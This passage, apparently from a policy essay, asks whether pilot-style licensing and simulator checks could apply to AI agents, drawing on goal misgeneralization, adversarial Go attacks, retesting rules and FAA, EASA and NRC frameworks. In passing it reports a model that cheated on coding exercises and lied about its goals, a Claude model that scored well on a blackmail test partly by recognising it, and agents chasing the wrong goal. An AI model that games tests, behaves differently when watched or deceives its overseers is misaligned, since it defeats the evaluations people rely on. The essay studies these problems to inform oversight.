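These particular faults won't carry over to a simulator check, which tests what candidates do rather than how they describe themselves. But the competency grading of airline pilots is structured like a questionnaire, with observable behaviours as the items and the competency as the trait. When a human pilot confirms an altitude with the controller, the instructor reasonably infers that the pilot noticed some doubt. A language model might ask for the same confirmation because transcripts of good pilots are full of them, and the instructor would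 give it the same credit. Instructors graded Project Bluebird's agents consistently, but the same grades could still predict different things for agents and trainees.

Some researchers think strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* notes that a widely used index of human values fails the requirement even between countries. A licensing authority does need to know that a pass predicts acceptable work by both people and machines, even if some test items work differently for the two.

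The bar examination for lawyers is a closer parallel to an operator's licence. Sühr and colleagues argue that publicity about models passing it encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. Nobody has shown that the lawyers were relying on the model's exam results. But the AI failed in a way that bar examiners have little reason to test for, because few human candidates who know the law would make up precedents.

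Another, older worry is who deserves credit for a pass. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recalls that programmers could study the puzzles in human intelligence tests, work out the solutions themselves and write them into the program, so the score reflected the programmers' intelligence. A held-out test prevents the crudest version of this, as long as it stays secret.

### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

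Two learned systems trained in the same way can deserve different amounts of trust. In 2020, researchers mostly at Google trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, all 50 scored close to 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. A model's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict how well it would cope with the pixelated ones compared with the other models.

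In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call the cause "underspecification". Many different solutions fit the training data and score equally well on the usual test, and the training process settles on one of them more or less arbitrarily. The same thing happened with ten models for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the usual test, and two models that had looked almost identical gave noticeably different estimates of risk.

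Pilots with the same grades also differ, but mostly in ways that instructors have seen before. Few people would have guessed that a random seed affected how well a model read pixelated images. A pass is therefore evidence only about the particular system that took the test, and a system retrained by the same recipe has to be tested again.

Today's leading models show a looser version of the problem. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. When Epoch AI gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The models come from different companies and differ in much more than a random seed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that one reason for such gaps is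 that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark.

### Skill in the service of the wrong goal

A system may also be as capable as its score suggests but have learned to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. The agent would have passed a check that kept the coin in its original place.

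In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

It isn't always clear what an agent should have learned. Langosco and colleagues trained a third agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. A person might also have been unsure whether colour or shape mattered, but could have asked.

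An operator's job is full of coincidences that an agent may learn to rely on. For example, an agent trained in a flight simulator where the nearest airport is always open may learn to divert to the nearest airport instead of the nearest usable one. It will pass any check in which the nearest airport is open. An agent that has learned this rule would fly a faultless approach to the nearest airport even when snow has closed it. A human pilot is unlikely to make that mistake, even if she has practised few diversions, because she knows she needs an airport where she can land.

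*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual remedies for poor generalization may not help here and can even do harm, because an agent that gets better at planning but still has the wrong goal will pursue that goal more effectively.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

These problems may persist even in very capable systems. The best evidence comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. The program KataGo plays Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games without playing Go well. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect. Human experts learned the method and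 used it unaided to beat KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against it (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One used a different trick and won 91 per cent of games. Another used a larger ring and won 56 per cent against a later version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move.

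The team also tried nine rounds of attack and defence, retraining KataGo against each new attacker. The final program rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against, but a new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defence, beat it in 81 per cent of games. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say that amateurs easily learn to spot the danger.

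The attackers found these weaknesses by deliberately searching for them. An autopilot may handle some combination of wind and ice badly, but nobody chooses the weather to exploit that, so a blind spot like KataGo's might never matter in a cockpit. It would matter more in an agent that screens payments for fraud, because fraudsters look for weaknesses. But for any agent, the results show that this level of skill doesn't guarantee that a system has grasped what a beginner grasps.

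### What the models of 2026 changed

Much of this evidence comes from narrow programs or from language models several generations old. Ilievski and colleagues' claim that systems trained on data struggle outside what they were trained on, while people adapt from a few examples, no longer holds as a general description.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim by experimenting. The organisers calibrated the difficulty on human volunteers. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had scored up to 99.9 per cent. On 96 per cent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. It did this partly by writing down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own, which looks much like the abstraction that only people were supposed to be capable of.

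That makes line 2 more plausible for the newest models than it was for the models of 2024. But the same benchmark gives two reasons for caution. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) said the company had been puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, and a person who had done both would surely have managed some simple 2D puzzles. Part of the cause was the surrounding software, which did not preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest level of effort, also scored lower with the standard software (62.7 per cent) than with software that kept its reasoning (98.6 per cent). An examiner who tests the model in one set-up may learn little about how it will do in another.

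Models also still differ in what they do well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in math and behind it in software engineering. The puzzle games test whether a model can discover a goal and reach it, but not whether it will keep to the goal its operators intended when it could reach a different one.

### People also fail outside their training

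A defender of AI agents can fairly reply that line 2 is doubtful for people too. The 747 pilots often struggled when familiar emergencies took unfamiliar forms, and the link between airline competency grades and performance in new events is unproven. Ilievski and colleagues note that people also overgeneralize, for instance by stereotyping.

This is true, and it lowers the standard an agent has to meet. If human checks are weaker evidence than their reputation suggests, it would be unfair to demand near-certainty from a machine. But it doesn't establish line 2 for the machine. Airlines also know from long experience how people fail. For example, they know that a startled pilot may pull back on the controls, so they can train for it and put a second pilot in the other seat. A second copy of the same agent would be a much poorer safeguard, since it would probably miss whatever the first one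 missed.

### Replies that repair the inference

More varied training can make a pass more informative, because it removes the coincidences that let an agent pass after learning the wrong thing. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. Varied practice helped pilots in a similar way.

It is hard to know what to vary in training. The CoinRun levels already differed in almost every other respect, but this did not help because nobody had thought to move the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained in randomly generated worlds could still learn the wrong goal. Choosing the training worlds by "regret", the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, worked better. This method favours worlds where pursuing a wrong goal lowers the score most,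 even if they are rare, so the developer does not have to guess the coincidence in advance. However, it was not fully reliable, and the experiments used simple grid worlds. The Go results also suggest that a system can train on many examples of a danger and still not learn the general idea.

Broad pretraining is the most promising remedy, because it can supply the general knowledge that justifies trusting a person who passes. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about snow, closed runways and what passengers want, so it may well have learned what an airport is for, even if its flight training never covered it. Anthropic found that training a model to give advice improved its conduct as an agent, which suggests that such knowledge can influence behaviour in new settings.

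But a system can fail to apply what it has learned, as GPT-4o's failed rhyme showed. Pretraining did not remove underspecification from the image models either. D'Amour and colleagues trained 30 more models from a shared starting point, pretrained on a far larger collection of pictures. The models scored about 86.2 per cent on ordinary photographs, with almost no variation, but the standard deviation of their scores was about 20 times as large on low-contrast images. Broad pretraining also makes it harder to tell whether a correct answer reflects common sense or memory. Ilievski and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones.

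The most direct fix would be to measure line 2 for learned systems. Researchers could give many agents a short check, run each agent through thousands of other scenarios, and see how well the check predicted performance in them. They could never test human trainees this much. The agents in the study would no longer need the short check, but researchers could use the results to judge how far to trust it for the next agent.

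It is hard to decide which agents count as "candidates of this kind". Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, many of them adapted from a handful of originals. A study of 100 agents built on three base models might amount to a study of three candidates, and a new base model could behave differently from all of them. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) would also require a test to give stable results when someone rewords the questions or updates the model, and to work consistently across languages and deployment settings. Nobody appears to have published a study like this for an operator's simulator check.

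### Evidence that takes its place

An agent can also take thousands of tests without tiring, and testers can start each one from any moment. They can return to the second before an engine fails, change only the wind, and run the test again with an agent that has no memory of the previous attempt, which they can't do with a pilot. Sühr and colleagues regard this ability to intervene as a major advantage of studying machines, because it lets researchers see which details of a situation a system responds to.

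Testing on this scale reduces the need to infer behaviour from a short check, because testers have directly observed the system in many of the situations that matter. It doesn't make the inference itself more reliable. For common situations, the testing is better evidence than any human licence provides, but it adds no evidence about situations it didn't cover, where common sense matters most.

Examiners can also get evidence from a model's internal workings, which they cannot do with a person. Researchers have used such evidence to show that one Claude model's perfect score on a blackmail test depended partly on recognising the test. At present, this method is better for catching a misleading pass than for showing that a pass is sound. To show that a pass was sound in the reactor example, researchers would have to find that the agent chose its action by working out where the heat was going,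 and that it would do the same with different alarms and a procedure it had never read. That would be a reason to trust it in an accident the examiners hadn't thought of, but nobody can yet trace a decision that completely through a large model.

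## What a licence for an AI agent would attach to

A licence for an AI agent would have to specify what had passed the check, even if the examiner had good reason to trust the result. A pilot's licence names a person, who is recognisably the same person a month after the check. An AI agent has no such natural boundary, because it consists of a model, the instructions developers give it before each job, the tools it can use (such as databases and other programs), and its permissions, meaning what it may do without asking anyone. Several companies may supply these parts and change them on different days.

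### Four ways to change one agent

In a hypothetical example, an airline uses an agent to reroute flights around thunderstorms. The agent reads the forecasts, plans a new route, calculates the fuel and passes the plan to a human dispatcher, who checks it and sends it to the crew. Before deploying the agent, the airline ran it through 3,000 simulated storms, and it never produced a dangerous plan. By the zero-failure bound, fewer than about 1 plan in 1,000 is dangerous in storms like those.

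Any of these changes would undermine that result:

| Part | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier switches to a newer version | The 3,000 runs describe a model that no longer does the work |
| Instructions | A manager adds "keep delays to a minimum" | The agent may choose gaps between storms that it used to avoid |
| Tools | The weather service sends updates every 30 minutes instead of every 5 | A gap may have closed by the time the agent plans a route through it |
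| Permissions | Plans go straight to the crew | No dispatcher catches a bad plan |

The change in permissions may not alter any plans, so the bound of 1 in 1,000 could still hold. But that bound is no longer good enough, because at 2,000 plans a day it allows up to two dangerous ones a day, and the airline had been relying on dispatchers to stop them.

An agent's performance also depends on the software and hardware around the model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on puzzle games when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers train a model on powerful computers and then run it on much smaller ones aboard the aircraft, which can introduce subtle differences. Under European guidance, a developer who changes the computer that runs the model must work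 out which safety evidence to redo, and the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

A licence for the storm agent would therefore have to list the exact version of every part. This is hard because many companies rent their models over the internet from suppliers, who decide when to replace them. The airline would need its supplier to commit to keeping the tested version running unchanged.

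### How much to retest after an update

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which changes during use. A developer can collect data from a learned system in service and train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. Nobody can approve every version of a learning system because it keeps changing, and the FAA treats such systems as a research topic.

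Some language-model agents are hard to place in this scheme because they keep notes from one job to the next, even if their model never changes. After a few months, those notes could influence an agent as much as its instructions do. An examiner could require the agent to start each job without notes, or treat the notes as a part that changes and retest the agent at intervals.

For updates to learned systems, the FAA wants retesting to be "sufficient and proportional" but has yet to say what that means. It already has a scale of this kind for pilots, with five levels of training for those who move to a new version of an aircraft. A rough equivalent for agents might look like this:

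| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New colours on the dispatcher's screen | None |
| A corrected airport database in the same format | Partial: scenarios that use the database, plus a random sample of the rest |
| Reworded instructions | Partial: a large random sample of all scenarios |
| A new permission | Full for the work it allows, followed by a period of supervision |
| Any further training, or a new model | Full |

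Reworded instructions need a wide sample because even an innocent change of wording can greatly alter how often a language model fails.

An AI agent needs a full retest after any further training, however small the correction. In an ordinary program, an engineer can trace which functions use a changed line of code and concentrate the tests on those. A neural network has no such divisions, and the numbers that developers adjust to correct one answer also help to produce many others. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the usual measure of a software test's thoroughness, the share of the code it runs, is useless for a neural network because a single input can exercise the whole network. Further training can have serious side effects, as it did for the model that learned to cheat on coding exercises and then lied about its goals.

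A developer can save some effort by running the old and new versions on the same scenarios and comparing the results. The new version can fail only where the old one also failed or where the two differ, so

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(outcomes differ)

If the outcomes match in all 3,000 runs, the second term is below about 0.1 per cent. That is low enough for an agent that is allowed to fail once in 100 tasks. For an agent allowed to fail only once in 100,000, the developer would need at least 300,000 matching runs, so the comparison saves little testing.

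Retesting takes time, and meanwhile the old version keeps making the mistake that the update was meant to correct. The airline could temporarily withdraw a permission. If the storm agent misjudges hail, dispatchers can plan routes around hail themselves until the new version has passed.

### Many copies with the same weakness

Each pilot needs a licence, but an airline could run hundreds of copies of an agent under one. Suppose the copies carry out a million tasks a day, and each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong:

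1,000,000 × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 10 failures a day

Suppose copies of one model handle a million tasks a day and fail at ten of them, the same average rate as a human workforce. People fail for many different reasons, but the copies may all fail for the same one, such as a rare kind of garbled weather report that every copy misreads. If a fault at a weather centre garbles the reports for 1 per cent of one day's tasks, the copies will fail 10,000 times. If one person in 20 misreads such reports, the human workforce will fail about 500 times, and the other workers will soon phone to ask what has gone wrong.

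An average failure rate does not show this difference, so a licensing authority should also ask how many failures could happen at once. An airline might limit that number by splitting the work between models from two developers. This would help less if the developers had trained their models on much the same text, because the models might then share weaknesses.

A correction can reach every copy of an AI agent overnight, while an airline needs months to put all its pilots through the simulator. A fault that occurs ten times a day across the copies also gives engineers many cases to study, whereas a single pilot might meet it once in a career. But an update can spread a new fault just as quickly, and it may not fix the old one. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company updated the whole fleet's software to correct the problem.

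Developers can reduce that risk by giving an update to a few copies first, though rare faults will take longer to find this way. If the new version handles 1 per cent of the million daily tasks, or 10,000 a day, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks would cause about ten failures on the first day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would take ten days on average to appear.

### The FAA's objection to treating AI as a person

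Licensing an agent seems to conflict with one of the FAA's principles, "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." The agency gives two main reasons for this principle. The first is that "personifying AI can erode safety by creating ambiguity on the assignment of responsibility". When automation takes over a person's work, responsibility moves to the system's designer, and calling an AI a "copilot" obscures that. The second is that an AI system may normally do what a person would do but malfunctions in notably different ways, and a pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may try to reason with it when it goes wrong.

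Both reasons justify caution about the word "licence", which could suggest that the agent itself has promised something. Neither is an argument against giving an agent a simulator check. The second supports designing new checks for agents, since it implies that those made for humans test for the wrong faults.

The FAA called the roadmap a living document, but Version I appears to be the only one so far. The government's general position hasn't changed much either. In September 2026 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said AI would enter the airspace gradually and remain under human oversight, according to *Duffy* (Ryan, 2026).

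### Assuring the learning process

The European agency, EASA, puts more weight on how the developer produced the system, which it assesses through what it calls "learning assurance". The developer has to show that it found and corrected errors in the training process, that the system performs as well as required, and that it copes well enough with new or slightly altered inputs. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explained that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

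In the process Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, developers check that the training data represent the conditions in which the system will work, test the model on separate data, and keep records that let an auditor trace any released version back to the raw data. Aviation regulators already do something similar for pilots when they inspect flying schools as well as examining students.

EASA also asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the model could do on new data. Such limits usually hold only if the new data resemble the old, so they help little with events nobody foresaw. Learning assurance is also difficult for anyone who builds an agent on another company's language model. The airline in the storm example could document its own instructions and simulations, but only the supplier knows what went into the model.

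EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025, it responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

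In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on "advanced automation", in which the human may be somewhere else or not involved at all, and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft would cover an air traffic control agent that learned by trial and error, but the rules for agents built on language models are still some way off.

The FAA, by contrast, has worried that an international standard now in preparation pays too much attention to the development process and too little to the finished system, Bezzecchi and colleagues report. It wants evidence about the system as deployed, such as how large its errors are and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This is closer to how a pilot is checked, even though the FAA is the agency that objects most firmly to treating AI as a person.

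Its first agreement of this kind covers a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network comes from Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the paper's authors. Engineers can compare it with the slower conventional calculation it replaces, and pilots can ignore its advice. Neither would be true of an agent that handles emergencies.

Aviation regulators grade systems from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The Collins network is level D. The first edition of the international standard, due in mid-2026, was to cover only levels C and D, because its drafters could not agree on guidance for A and B. An agent that took over from the pilot in an engine failure just after V1 would almost certainly be level A. In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in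 three to five years.

### Who can hold an operator's licence

An agent could not get a human operator's licence today, however well it did in the check. The rules for pilots, for example, assume that the applicant is human. An applicant for a full US airline pilot's licence must be at least 23 and of good moral character, and needs a medical certificate to fly.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC licenses "individuals" as reactor operators, and its rules require them to pass a medical examination. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that "individual" in patent law means a human being, and so refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor. A court would very probably interpret the word the same way for reactors, which would restrict operator licences to humans.

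Part 53, the NRC's new set of rules for advanced reactors, does not change this. It adds a category of "generally licensed" operators for plants whose safety depends little on what operators do, but the NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026) treats them, like other operators, as personnel. The NRC expects the examinations at these plants to be smaller because they will rely less on people. Automation is thus treated as part of the plant's equipment and covered by the operating company's licence.

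The NRC guidance requires a company that designs an examination to list the knowledge and skills the job needs, match each to a test, and document those that no test covers. The company must also update the list when the plant's equipment or procedures change. A similar record would be worth keeping for AI agents, because it would at least let users see which knowledge and skills had not been tested.

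### A combined approach

If an agent can't hold a licence, a company could still hold one to use a particular agent for particular work. No single kind of evidence would justify such a licence, but several kinds together might.

The airline would begin with the storm agent's design. The supplier would disclose how the model was trained and its known weaknesses, and the airline would work out what happens if each part fails. The airline would also put some limits outside the model. A short conventional program could reject any route that leaves less than the legal reserve of fuel. Engineers could verify that program in the traditional way, though it would enforce only the rules that somebody thought to write. The FAA is studying such arrangements, in which a monitor checks a learned system's output and a simpler backup takes over if necessary. It asks why a backup that is guaranteed to be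 safe should not do the job all the time. In this case, the backup would send every flight on a long detour.

Simulator checks would come next, using scenarios the developers had not seen, and experienced dispatchers would judge the results. As with Project Bluebird's agents, the judges should fail plans that turned out well but left no margin for error.

The agent could then start work under supervision. At 2,000 plans a day, it would complete 300,000 in 150 days. If none were dangerous, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 100,000. But winter and summer storms differ, so a winter record would be weak evidence about the summer. The record would also depend on dispatchers noticing bad plans, and people who approve hundreds of good ones in a row tend to stop looking closely. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The airline could measure the dispatchers' attention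 by inserting faulty plans, much as airports add fake weapon images to the X-rays that security staff inspect.

If the record was good, the airline could gradually widen the agent's permissions. It might first let the agent send short detours straight to the crew, while diversions to another airport still went through a dispatcher. Regulators would approve each step separately, as London and Danks proposed for automated vehicles. Monitoring would continue throughout, and a log would record which version of each part was used to produce each plan, so that investigators could find other flights affected by the same fault.

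Withdrawing a licence is the hardest part to get right. An airline can take a pilot off duty after a serious mistake and keep flying, but if an agent makes one, every copy is suspect, and the regulator may have to stop them all at once, as regulators grounded the 737 MAX. The airline would then need enough dispatchers, still in practice, to take over the work that day. If it had let most of them go, it would be under pressure to keep a faulty agent running. A regulator should therefore make the airline show, perhaps once a year, that it can manage without the agent.

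### Who would be accountable

The FAA holds that an AI system "is not accountable for anything" and that its designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law puts the responsibility elsewhere. For a flight, the law currently puts much of it on the captain. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) cites the rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. It also lists pilot licensing among the procedures that need updating for AI. Holding the captain in the storm example responsible for accepting the agent's route makes some sense, because she could refuse it. It would make little sense if she could not tell that the route was bad, or if nobody was on board to refuse it.

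"Designer" is also ambiguous for an agent. One company trained the model, another may have written the instructions and connected the tools, and the airline decided what the agent could do unsupervised. After an accident, each could blame the others. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible under advanced automation, but does not answer the question.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to take responsibility for how an automated vehicle drives. The same approach would suit AI agents. An airline that uses an agent should normally hold the licence, because it chooses the agent's instructions, tools and permissions and can stop it at any time. The model's supplier should be responsible for the accuracy of what it disclosed and for any change it made without notice. A pilot has a strong reason to fly carefully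 and report faults in the aircraft, because losing her licence would end her living. An agent loses nothing when it is suspended, so the penalty has to be large enough to matter to the companies that decide how to use it.
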